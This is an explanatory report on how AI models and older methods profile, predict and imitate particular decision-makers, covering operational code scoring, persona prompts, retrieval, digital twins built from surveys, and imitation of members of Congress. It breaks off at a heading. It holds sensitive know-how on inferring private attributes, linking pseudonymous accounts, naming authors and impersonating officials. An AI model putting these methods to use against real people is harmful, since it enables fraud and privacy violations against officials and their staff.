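# How well AI can model particular decision-makers, and what that makes possible

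## What does it mean to model a particular decision-maker?

Modelling a decision-maker means using the record one named person has left (speeches, interviews, votes, judgments, letters) to describe that person, forecast what they will do, or write and speak as they would. A decision-maker here is someone whose individual choices have large effects, such as a minister, a legislator, a judge, a central banker or a chief executive. Intelligence services and political psychologists have done this work by hand since the Second World War. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make it far cheaper. They also produce new text in the person's style on demand, which the older methods never did.

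A model of a particular decision-maker can yield three kinds of output. An inferred trait is a claim about what someone is like, such as that a finance minister is cautious and distrusts foreign investors. A predicted decision is a claim about an event, such as that she will block a merger. Imitated expression is a letter, recording or video meant to pass for hers. Researchers can check a trait against a questionnaire the person filled in, a predicted decision against what the person then did, and an imitation by testing whether people can spot it.

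Success at imitating a decision-maker's voice, predicting their choices or describing their character is little evidence of success at the other two. A good impressionist can imitate a prime minister without knowing how she will vote on pensions. A parliamentary clerk who assumes that every member follows the party will predict most votes correctly without knowing anything about the members' characters. Even an accurate description of someone's character may not be enough to predict a decision. A cautious central banker who faces rising prices and a failing bank in the same week could defend either raising or cutting rates as the cautious choice. A claim that an AI system "can simulate" a senator therefore means little unless it specifies which of these abilities was tested.

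The official's role in the scheme also matters. If a lobbyist studies a minister to write the letter most likely to win her over, the minister is the target, the person someone is trying to influence. If a fraudster phones her private secretary in the minister's voice and asks for a document, the secretary is the target and the minister is the impersonated person. The lobbyist needs to know what the minister cares about, but not her accent. The fraudster needs the accent and may get by without understanding her politics at all. Some knowledge of the secretary would help the fraudster, but the secretary may have left almost no public record. The minister can be on her guard when she reads a letter addressed to her, but not during a call she doesn't know is happening.

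### Leader profiles before language models

The best-known early profile is a wartime American psychoanalytic study of Adolf Hitler that ran to hundreds of pages. The Central Intelligence Agency later made such work routine. By the agency's own account, its lasting programme began with Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who founded its Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. The centre also used film. Brookings' tribute *Jerrold Post* describes a short film on the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin that opened with him repeating "Never again" over photographs of Nazi concentration camps.

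The agency's most regular product of this kind is the "visit piece", a short assessment that a president reads before meeting a foreign leader. *Intelligence Advantage*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the form to 1961, when John F. Kennedy complained about the quality of his intelligence reports. At its best, a visit piece covers the leader's personality, goals for the meeting, situation at home and prospects, as well as the subjects likely to cause friction. Jimmy Carter asked to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat" before the Camp David talks of 1978, and said decades later that the profiles had strengthened his resolve to seek a full treaty between Israel and Egypt.

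Academic profilers instead developed explicit questions and eventually turned to counting. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, Leites (1950) used the writings of Lenin and Stalin to reconstruct the rules by which Soviet leaders approached politics. George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, turned that study into ten general questions that could be answered from any leader's record. Five concern the political world (is it harmonious or full of conflict, and how far can one person steer events?) and five concern how best to act in it. Answering them still took an expert reader, and two experts might well answer differently.

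Stephen Walker and fellow political scientists replaced the expert's judgment with a scoring system, the Verbs in Context System, which reduces a speech to who does what to whom. Margaret Hermann, a political psychologist, built a parallel method, Leadership Trait Analysis. It also relies largely on word choice to score seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power and belief in one's own control over events. To score conceptual complexity, another of the traits, a coder weighs words such as "possibly" against words such as "certainly". Hermann preferred interview answers to prepared speeches because speechwriters often write the speeches.

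### Scoring a speech by hand

In Walker's system, a coder finds the transitive verbs, those in which someone acts on someone else, and notes whether the actor is the speaker's own side ("self") or anyone else ("other"). The coder then places each verb on a six-step scale: punish (−3), threaten (−2), oppose (−1), support or appeal (+1), promise (+2), reward (+3). *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2018) quotes Vladimir Putin: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The actor is self and the verb is a punishment, so the sentence scores −3.

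Here is a short speech by the invented president of an invented country.

| Sentence | Actor | Verb category | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Federation supports our bid for membership. | other | support | +1 |
| Its president has promised us a loan. | other | promise | +2 |
| Our southern neighbour sent us doctors. | other | reward | +3 |
| The coastal states oppose our fishing quota. | other | oppose | −1 |
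| The rebels shelled our port. | other | punish | −3 |
| We thank the doctors. | self | support | +1 |
| We have jailed the rebels' commanders. | self | punish | −3 |
| The winter was long. | none | none | none |

The index P-1, the speaker's view of the political universe, is the share of "other" verbs that are positive minus the share that are negative. It runs from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly) and depends only on each value's sign, not its size. Three of the five "other" verbs are positive and two are negative, so P-1 = 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. The same table gives P-4, the speaker's sense of control, as the share of all scored verbs in which self is the actor, which is 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29.

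The invented president's P-1 score of +0.20 is close to the average for leaders of "rogue" states. Dyson and Parent found an average of 0.15 among five such leaders and 0.48 among eleven leaders of mainstream states. But without the sentence about fishing quotas, the president's score would be 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50, close to the mainstream average. Because one sentence can change the score this much, serious applications need a lot of text. Dyson and Parent used software to analyze 1,057,709 of Putin's words. leadeR's *Operational Code Analysis (OCA)* guide shows how to compute all ten indices from a text with a single command in a free software package.

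Even with more text, a score can reflect things other than the president's beliefs. If rebels did shell the port, the low score partly reflects the shelling and only partly the president's outlook. Speeches can also reflect advisers' beliefs or what audiences expect. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) does not try to separate these from the president's own beliefs, and treats the result as the operational code of the whole administration. That may be good enough for forecasting what a government does, but it is a weaker basis for claims about one person's mind.

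### How well the profiles predicted behaviour

Forecasts written down before the event would be the most persuasive evidence, but few are public. One is the wartime study of Hitler, which correctly called suicide "the most plausible outcome" of defeat. According to the CIA's account, people have since asked whether other cornered autocrats would kill themselves, but few have done so. The profile therefore identified something particular to Hitler that a general rule about dictators would have missed. However, it is a single forecast, and it is famous partly because it came true.

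Visit pieces provide more cases, with mixed results. CSIS compared 34 declassified assessments and related reports on African leaders, from 1961 to 1987, with 63 memos, public statements and press reports. The analysts correctly predicted that Liberia's William Tubman would press Lyndon Johnson about foreign debt, and recognized that Senegal's Léopold Senghor saw himself as a mediator between Arabs and Israelis. But they repeatedly missed world issues that the leaders raised, such as Berlin in the 1960s and Lebanon in the 1980s, and they kept listing Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) as a likely topic, though no account of the meetings mentions it. CSIS gives examples but no hit rate, and the record is full of redactions, so we can't tell from it how often the agency was right.

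Walker and colleagues tested the link between scores and conduct more formally. They inferred from twelve speeches by George H. W. Bush and eight by Bill Clinton that Bush's administration would be less cooperative and less flexible in a conflict than Clinton's. They then analysed 159 American moves, coded from newspaper reports of dealings with Panama, Iraq, Haiti and the Bosnian Serbs. The two administrations were equally hostile on average, which did not support the inference about cooperation. There was more support for the inference about flexibility. Bush's administration was about as hostile after a friendly move by the opponent as after an unfriendly one, while the Clinton administration's response varied, most of all in Haiti, where the average American move scored +0.40 after a cooperative step by the other side and −10.07 after a hostile one.

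The pattern is real, but it is hard to attribute to the two men themselves. Bush faced Panama and Iraq, Clinton faced Haiti and the Bosnian Serbs, and no conflict in the data involved both presidents, so any difference between them could be due to their opponents. Walker and colleagues reply that the four opponents were about equally hostile, which helps, though opponents can differ in many other ways. The speeches also came from across each president's time in office, and some were given after the events in question, so the study shows a fit between the presidents' words and actions but doesn't forecast the actions.

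Putin is the harder case because we can see when his scores changed. Dyson and Parent found that his overall P-1 matched the mainstream average of 0.48, although he was far more hostile when he spoke about terrorism, and his sense of control was unusually high. On the United States, the European Union and NATO, his score averaged 0.54 before 2014 and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016, and the drop came after Russia's intervention in Ukraine. Dyson and Parent take this as a sign that Putin is an opportunist who found his reasons afterwards, and they concede that an opportunist is by definition difficult to predict. He may instead have been hiding his intentions, since a leader who plans an attack has every reason to sound normal beforehand. Dyson and Parent had no private speech to check against. On either reading, the index would not have warned an analyst in early 2014. The study appeared before the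 full-scale invasion of 2022.

*Do Campaign Speeches Predict Foreign Policy?* (Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young, 2023) reports a more favourable result. It applied both operational code analysis and Leadership Trait Analysis to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The profile pointed to a president who would avoid entanglements beyond immediate American interests, and Özdamar and colleagues judged his later Middle East policy consistent with it. They may be right, but this does not show what the scoring added, because Trump campaigned on the slogan "America First" and a voter with no training in content analysis could have made the same forecast.

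### Making a language model stand for one person

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. By default, it does not write as any particular person. A digital twin is a model set up to answer or act as one real, identified person would, and there are several ways to make one.

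The simplest way to model a particular decision-maker is with a persona prompt, such as "You are the governor of the central bank; answer as she would", perhaps with a page of biography. The model then draws on whatever it learned about her in training. The training data may include thousands of articles about a head of government but next to nothing about a district judge. In the judge's case, the model will fill the gap with its general idea of a judge, and its answer will sound just as confident.

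Retrieval gives the model the record it is missing. The builder cuts the governor's speeches, testimony and interviews into passages, and software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks about mortgage lending, for example, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model with the question. This doesn't change the model itself. If the governor has never spoken about mortgages, retrieval will return the nearest thing she did say, which may be misleading.

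Further training, called fine-tuning, does change the model. The builder adjusts the model's internal settings step by step so that it assigns a higher probability to each actual next word in the governor's own text. This is good for picking up her rhythm and pet phrases. But the training rewards matching her wording, so any improvement in predicting her decisions is a by-product that someone has to test for separately. Builders often combine all of these methods, but, like Walker's verb counts, none of them captures what she thinks but never says.

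The CIA now has a chatbot that plays foreign leaders for its analysts. Early public attempts were poor. When CSIS asked leading chatbots in 2024 what Kenya's president, William Ruto, might raise with Joe Biden, it found the answers "ranged from unexceptional to unacceptable". Those models are now several generations old, and CSIS's question relied only on what they already knew, without using any of the other methods above.

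### Baselines and leakage

To show that it captures anything about a legislator as an individual, a model must predict her votes better than a simple baseline, such as the rule that she always votes with her party. If she votes with her party 95% of the time, a model with 93% accuracy does worse than that rule, and one with 96% accuracy gets only one more vote right in every hundred. The model's accuracy on the five votes in a hundred when she breaks with her party matters more, since those are the votes a lobbyist or a foreign ministry would most like to foresee.

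The other outputs also need baselines. A personality estimate should be more accurate than the average for people of the same age and occupation. A fake speech by the governor should fool more readers than one written in a generic central banker's style. Otherwise, the model has learned how people in her job speak but nothing specific to her.

Leakage is a subtler way to get a flattering result, in which a model appears to predict an outcome it already had access to. If a model's training text runs to 2025 and it is asked how a judge would rule in a case from 2022, it may reproduce the ruling, or newspaper commentary on it, instead of predicting. Removing the names does not reliably help, because the facts of a well-known case identify it. Retrieved passages can also leak the outcome if they include a later interview in which the judge explains the decision, and so can a case summary whose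 author already knew who had won. Human profilers have the same problem, known as hindsight.

The remedy is to test the model only on decisions made after its training text ends, without giving it access to any later documents, or better still to publish its predictions before the decision. Test cases then accumulate slowly, since the committee that sets American interest rates, for example, holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. A year of forecasting therefore yields eight votes per member, and many of those will be unanimous.

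## How accurately can a model predict one person's traits, answers and choices?

Ordinary people are much easier to test a model on than central bankers. Researchers can ask a thousand volunteers the same hundred questions, hide the answers from the model, and repeat the questions two weeks later to see how often each person's answers stay the same. Central bankers and finance ministers won't agree to this, so most of what we know about modelling a single person comes from members of the public who filled in surveys, posted on Reddit or played small games for money.

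### Guessing facts from what someone writes

People's posts often reveal things they didn't mean to share. Someone who mentions a daughter's driving test is probably over 35, and someone who complains about a particular tram line probably lives near it. In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could make such inferences from Reddit comments. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), a study of defences, still uses a version of their prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game. The model reasons through the comments step by step and then gives its three best guesses.

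A model is more likely to be right with three guesses than with one, and relying on stereotypes can also raise its accuracy. If most nurses in a dataset are women, a model that reads about a long shift on the ward and answers "female" will usually be right, though it has inferred only the writer's job. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses a stricter prompt that asks for one attribute at a time, tells the model not to guess from stereotypes, and has it answer "Unknown" unless the posts contain concrete clues, such as a retirement or the ages of someone's children.

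Finer detail is harder to predict. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave several models 50 tweets per user and asked for the user's occupation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse when the categories became narrower, while Gemini held up best. Models can also infer some traits without any posts. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports up to 84.7% accuracy in inferring the ethnicity of voters in Florida and North Carolina from their names, against 68.2% for an established method that combines surname and address. Accuracy reached 99.2% for Indian members of parliament from constituencies reserved for particular groups, though press coverage of MPs in the training data may have helped.

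Attribute inference adds little to what is known about a head of government, whose age, education and birthplace are public. It is more useful against the people around the leader, such as an adviser or private secretary who has no encyclopedia entry but has spent ten years posting about running routes and school fees.

### Linking accounts and naming authors

Many of those people post under pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that outperformed older methods at linking such accounts to real identities or to each other. It needs only public models and standard software. A model's provider would struggle to spot the misuse, because the separate steps of summarising, searching and ranking each look harmless.

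The newest models can sometimes identify a text's author without searching the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of possible authors or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the model was not recalling a published answer. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it rated its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

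How well this works depends on how much of the person's writing the model has probably seen. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. Asking the model how familiar it is with a person may therefore be a useful quick check before using a persona prompt. Desai and colleagues showed that the answer predicts success at naming authors. It may or may not predict success at other tasks, because the model might recognise someone's writing only by a superficial habit, such as frequent use of semicolons.

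### Personality scores from posts

Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A questionnaire scores each trait, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers can compare a model's predictions with those scores. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging 867 words per person. The models then tried to fill in a 60-item questionnaire as each person would. The team compared the resulting trait scores with the person's real scores and with the scores the same models produced without the posts.

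The posts helped only in some cases. GPT-4's estimates of openness were off by 0.50 points on average when it had read the posts and by 0.58 when it had read nothing, so the posts reduced the error by 0.08 points. Scores drawn at random from a large reference population were off by 0.68 points, but that is a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw misses by about 40% more on average than guessing the mean every time.

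The average also obscures a large difference between users. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model that rated every Facebook user as highly open would produce much the same pattern. Across the study, predictions were mostly better for people with middling scores on a trait than for those with very high or low scores, whom a profiler would most want to identify.

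But Di Cursi and colleagues tested old models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three are small enough to run on a good laptop. The study shows how easily a low average error can be mistaken for insight, but we can't infer from it how a current model would perform given ten times as much text.

### Digital twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of digital twins, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and views on society, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances) and a Big Five personality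 questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

The first version of the study became famous for a score of 85%. This is a normalised accuracy, the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, rather than the share of answers the twins got right. Normalising is reasonable because a model shouldn't be expected to agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study on Claude Opus 5.5, and this table shows the results. The third column is each survey score divided by 79.5%, the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers.

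| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Big Five error (1–5 scale) | Game error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Same answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

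"Same answer for everyone" predicts the most common answer to each survey question, or the average score for traits and games. It reaches 75% on the normalised scale, and a model given someone's demographics does barely better. The interview adds nine percentage points of raw accuracy over demographics, and survey answers on other questions add about three more.

That gain is real. To make sure of it, Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview and hid the answer to each question they were testing. They estimate that participants still stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions during the interview, and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no workplace supervisor. Randomly removing four-fifths of the transcript still left accuracy at 67.1%.

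The personality results were about as good. Given both the interview and the survey, the model closed about half the gap between the demographic prediction and the person's own consistency. The study also reports a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual traits, but the demographic prediction already scored 0.73. A correlation across one person's traits can be high simply because most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic.

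Personal information did not help the models predict choices in the games, the only part of the study in which a choice affected what anyone earned. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. Other games test whether people will trust a partner or pay into a common pot. No prompted version of the model did meaningfully better than the group average, though participants were fairly consistent when they played again. The models tended to predict whichever choice earned the most money, and adding the interviews did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without showing how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake.

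The study also leaves open whether hearing a person's voice would improve predictions, because participants spoke their answers aloud but the models saw only transcripts. The exact phrasing mattered little, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when a model reduced each interview to bullet points. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites studies that inferred sensitive attributes from images and Big Five traits from people's conversations with chatbots, but these provide little evidence about recordings. Results from text don't support a vendor's claim to read a minister's temperament from a video clip. That claim would need its own test against questionnaires filled in by the people in the clips.

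### Working out normalised accuracy

The interview data are not public, so much of the later work uses a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The team asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money over several weeks. They held back 88 of the questions, spread over 17 tasks, built twins from the answers to the rest, and later asked participants those 88 again.

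For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 1 if the twin matches the person and 0 if it doesn't. For a numerical question it is

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| ÷ range of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. On this measure, the twins averaged 71.72%, and people answering the same questions again averaged 81.72% against their own earlier answers. Dividing the first average by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 87.8% (the paper prints 87.67%).

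Random guessing scored 59.17% on the same measure. Dividing that by the human consistency score of 81.72% gives guessing a normalised accuracy of 72%, so normalised accuracy can make even poor predictions look good. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between random guessing and human consistency the twins closed. They gained 12.55 of a possible 22.55 points, or 56%.

### The average answer as a baseline

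Random guessing is still too easy to beat. A harder baseline is the average answer, where the prediction for each person is the average of people's answers to that question. Suppose four people answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Person | Actual answers | Average-answer rule | Overshooting twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 2, 7 | 8, 3, 6 | 10, 1, 8 |
| Ben | 7, 4, 7 | 8, 3, 6 | 6, 5, 8 |
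| Chloe | 9, 4, 5 | 8, 3, 6 | 10, 5, 4 |
| Dev | 7, 2, 5 | 8, 3, 6 | 6, 1, 4 |

The average-answer rule is off by exactly one point every time, so its accuracy is 90%. If people repeat their own answers with 95% accuracy, its normalised accuracy is about 95%. But it makes the same prediction for all four people, so it can't show whether Ana or Ben is keener on anything. The twin's predictions in the last column are too extreme, but they put each person on the correct side of the average for every question. They are also off by one point every time, so the twin gets the same 90% accuracy as the average-answer rule, even though only the twin captures how people differ.

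Correlation can show whether a model distinguishes one person from another, but only if we calculate it across people. Across the three questions for Ana alone, the average-answer rule correlates with her answers at 0.99, because she, like the others, gives her lowest number to the second question. Across the four people for one question, the rule predicts the same answer for everyone, so its correlation can't be calculated, while the twin's correlation is 1.

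*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) applied this baseline to four public datasets. The average answer was more accurate than the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On Twin-2K-500 it scored 75.56% and the twins scored 72.65%. These scores come from a reconstruction of the original scoring, which gave slightly different totals from the original. As a share of human consistency, the average answer reached 92.6%, using no information about the person, while the twins reached 89.0%, using hundreds of the person's answers.

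They then subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving how far each person departs from it. Because Twin-2K-500 asked some questions twice, they could separate the stable part of these departures from the part that changes between occasions. About 61% of the variation was stable. Nearly all of this stable part was specific to the question, as when someone is unusually strict about crime and unusually relaxed about tax, and little came from some people giving generally higher answers. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

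Although a tenth is small, the twins did contain some information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions from a related set of twins between people, the link with individual departures almost disappeared. The records also contained useful information that the twins missed. An ordinary statistical model using the same records explained 15.4% of the departures in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the language model, though the statistical model had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question.

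The average-answer rule has a similar advantage, because it relies on other people having already answered the same question. Those answers are easy to get for a survey, but there may be no average to use for a decision that only one person will ever make.

### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to views on hiring by algorithm. Many of the materials were new, which lowers the risk of leakage. Each twin now had all of its person's earlier answers.

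| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They did help tell people apart, but the correlation was only 0.197, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

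The title refers to five ways the twins distorted people. Their answers varied too little and leaned on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people who were well educated, well off or politically moderate. They trusted other people and technology more than their originals did. They were also too rational and too well informed. The earlier Twin-2K-500 tests include a large example of this. When asked about a flu that kills 10% of patients and a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death, about 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, put the question to several other models and found refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%.

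Park and colleagues have since checked their own simulations for these distortions, with a more encouraging result. When the simulations were given both the interview and the survey, their answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the reverse. The simulations were also 13.5 points more accurate than guessing the most common answer, so they did more than reproduce an average.

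Several differences between the studies could explain this. One used Claude Opus 5.5, while Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, although they got no better results with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The studies also scored predictions differently, and a rule that always guesses the middle does better when near misses earn partial credit than when only an exact match counts.

The most likely explanation is that Park and colleagues' source material was more closely related to the questions. They largely used what people had said about politics, religion and family to predict their other answers on those topics. The other twins had to predict opinions on hiring algorithms from personality tests and shopping choices. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the question-specific differences that the twins captured made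 up 13.4% of the variation between people. On 29 other questions, they made up only 0.4%, although people had stable individual views on those questions to about the same degree.

Adding real answers from some participants does not fix this. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce an experiment's average result while revealing little about which people differ from it. Real answers can correct a wrong average, but if the twins' predictions don't distinguish between individuals, the real answers can't make them do so.

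### Reorganising a person's history

If relevance matters this much, sorting a person's history might help a model find the relevant parts. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tried this on 100 people from Twin-2K-500. A model rewrote each survey transcript as three profiles, covering the person's background, decision-making and values. Twins given the profiles were 1.27 percentage points more accurate than twins given the raw transcript on one small model, and 1.19 points more accurate on another.

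Most of the gain came from the profile of what people value, and it appeared mainly on questions about whether they would buy a product at a given price. Those questions made up a third of the items but only one of the 17 tasks. When every task was weighted equally, only one of the two overall gains remained significant. The profile of how people make decisions, which a political analyst would most like to have, added no significant overall improvement. The main results also don't compare the twins with the average answer, so a twin that gained a point may still have been less accurate than that average.

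In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, the same three researchers (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) got a larger gain from a narrower task, predicting only the answers to the purchase questions. A program searched for the survey answers that helped to predict these choices and selected seven questions about spending restraint and liking distinctive brands. In a test on 30 new people and 20 new products, replacing the full transcript with the answers to these seven questions raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% against one round of human answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% against another. This was better than the 50% expected from a coin flip but still far below the 85% rate at which people matched their own earlier choices. Larger models that read the full transcript were not detectably more accurate than the small model with only the seven answers.

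Rewriting can also lose information. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey that wasn't designed for this. The twins were more accurate when given a person's full past answers as a dialogue than when given a narrative summary of them. One model had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and another had the highest correlation across people, 0.59, which is three times the correlation in the funhouse study. The survey's questions about work, family and household probably overlap a good deal, which would make each answer easier to predict from the others.

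Zhang and Ma found the same thing with personality questionnaires, where a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as everything the person had said. Someone who wants to predict one kind of choice should probably look for a few records of similar choices before building a complete profile of the person.

### What survey answers can tell us about consequential decisions

Survey answers don't bind the people who give them. A minister who raises taxes has to pay them and faces lobbying beforehand and attacks afterwards, while a survey participant who favours higher taxes faces none of this. The economic games come closest to a real decision, and in those games predictions based on a two-hour interview were no more accurate than the group average. Five games with small prizes are very different from a cabinet meeting, but the result gives no reason to expect that survey accuracy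 would carry over to one. The twins also tend to give sensible, well-informed answers, which is a handicap in predicting a minister's mistakes.

Officials also leave a different kind of record from survey participants. Participants talked at length about their childhoods, families and brushes with the law, and had little reason to hide what they thought. A finance minister's public record is far more guarded, but she may have faced much the same question before. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of what was particular to that person on a question, against a tenth for the twin, so a senator's votes on the last four farm bills may be more useful for predicting the next vote than any amount of biography. To find out how well models predict legislators, judges and central bankers, researchers have to test them on those officials' actual decisions.

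Surveys also fix the options in advance, so a twin answering one never has to predict that someone will ask for a review, trade their vote for something else or delay the decision until after an election. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the interview-based results the strongest evidence of fidelity to a particular person, but points out that they cover only recorded answers. They do not show that a twin could pass as the person in live conversation, least of all with people who know the person well.

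No one can compute a normalised accuracy for most important decisions, because the decision-maker makes them only once. A judge cannot decide the same case again two weeks later without remembering the first ruling. When a prediction is wrong, we may never know how much was due to the model's errors and how much to a choice that could have gone either way.

The number of predictions also matters. A market researcher with a thousand twins can tolerate many individual errors because some cancel out, but a lobbyist trying to predict one minister's decision can't rely on that. Even the best prompted version in the interview study got more than one in four survey answers wrong, and the overall score doesn't show which ones.

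## How well do models predict legislators, judges and central bankers?

Researchers have built models of named members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. They checked the models against public records of votes in Congress, justices' questions to lawyers in court, and the Fed's interest-rate decisions. The best reported accuracies are around 90%, but simple rules also predict well, because legislators usually vote with their party and the Fed usually leaves its interest rate unchanged.

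### Tweets in a politician's name

*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used more than 3 million posts and reposts from the official Twitter (now X) accounts of members of Congress, going back to 2011, to make a small language model write tweets as particular members. The simplest version of the model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, had only a generic prompt. The second had a persona prompt that named the member. The third added one of the member's earlier tweets, which software retrieved because it resembled the tweet the model had to write.

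To test the imitations, Helm and colleagues took 200 tweets that each member had posted since the start of 2023. They gave the model the first 20 characters of 100 of these tweets to complete. A simple classifier then tried to separate the completed tweets from the other 100, which were entirely real. The model's detectability is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right. A classifier can find small differences even between two batches of real tweets by the same person, so they measured those differences too and used them as a floor, since an imitation can't be expected to resemble the member's tweets more closely than those tweets resemble each other.

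Naming the member made the tweets harder to detect on average, and adding an earlier tweet made them harder still. Even so, only 16 of 100 randomly chosen members had a model at or below their own floor. Sixty-three of the models beat the highest floor of any member, but that standard is much more lenient because the highest floor belongs to someone whose real tweets were unusually easy to tell apart.

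The model also had help that a forger would lack. Every imitation began with 20 characters of the real tweet, and the software chose the earlier tweet for its similarity to the real one. If that search used the whole real tweet and not just its opening, the result gave the model information about the rest. The classifier had only a numerical summary of each tweet's meaning, which could easily miss a wrong nickname or an invented town hall meeting that a member's press secretary would notice. Staff often write the posts on official accounts, so the model may have learned the office's style rather than the member's.

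### From invented tweets to votes

Helm and colleagues then used the invented tweets to predict votes on 13 bills. For each bill, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions, such as whether the member supported its COVID-19 relief measures. Each member's model answered every question 20 times in the form of a tweet, guided by the member's most relevant tweet from before the vote. Software converted the answers into numbers and placed the members on a map, with those who answered alike close together. The researchers predicted each member's vote from the votes of the nearest neighbours on the map.

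The method therefore needs other members' votes on the same bill, so a lobbyist couldn't use it to predict how a bill will fare before anyone has voted. In the test, it used nine-tenths of the votes to predict the rest.

The median accuracy across the 13 bills was 0.87, compared with 0.62 for a map made from the retrieved tweets alone. Helm and colleagues conclude that the model turned tweets with little bearing on the vote into something more informative. The model did add information, but much of it may have been the member's party. The retrieved tweets came without names, but the prompt named the member, and a model that recognises a politician's name will often know the party too. On a bill that divides the House by party, any map that separates Republicans from Democrats will get nearly every vote right.

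It is therefore more informative to compare the map with the rule that members vote with their party. On bills where this rule was accurate, the map did about as well, and sometimes worse, as on the American Rescue Plan of 2021. It did better on bills that divided members of the same party. This is the study's best evidence that the models captured something beyond party, although that could be membership of a faction rather than anything particular to one person. The accuracies are also slightly inflated, as Helm and colleagues acknowledge, because the team tried several neighbourhood sizes for each bill and reported the one that scored highest.

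Leakage is a risk for the older bills. Meta released the model in April 2024, and most of the 13 votes took place around then or later. But the model's training data may well have included reports of how members voted on the Rescue Plan three years earlier.

### The flip score

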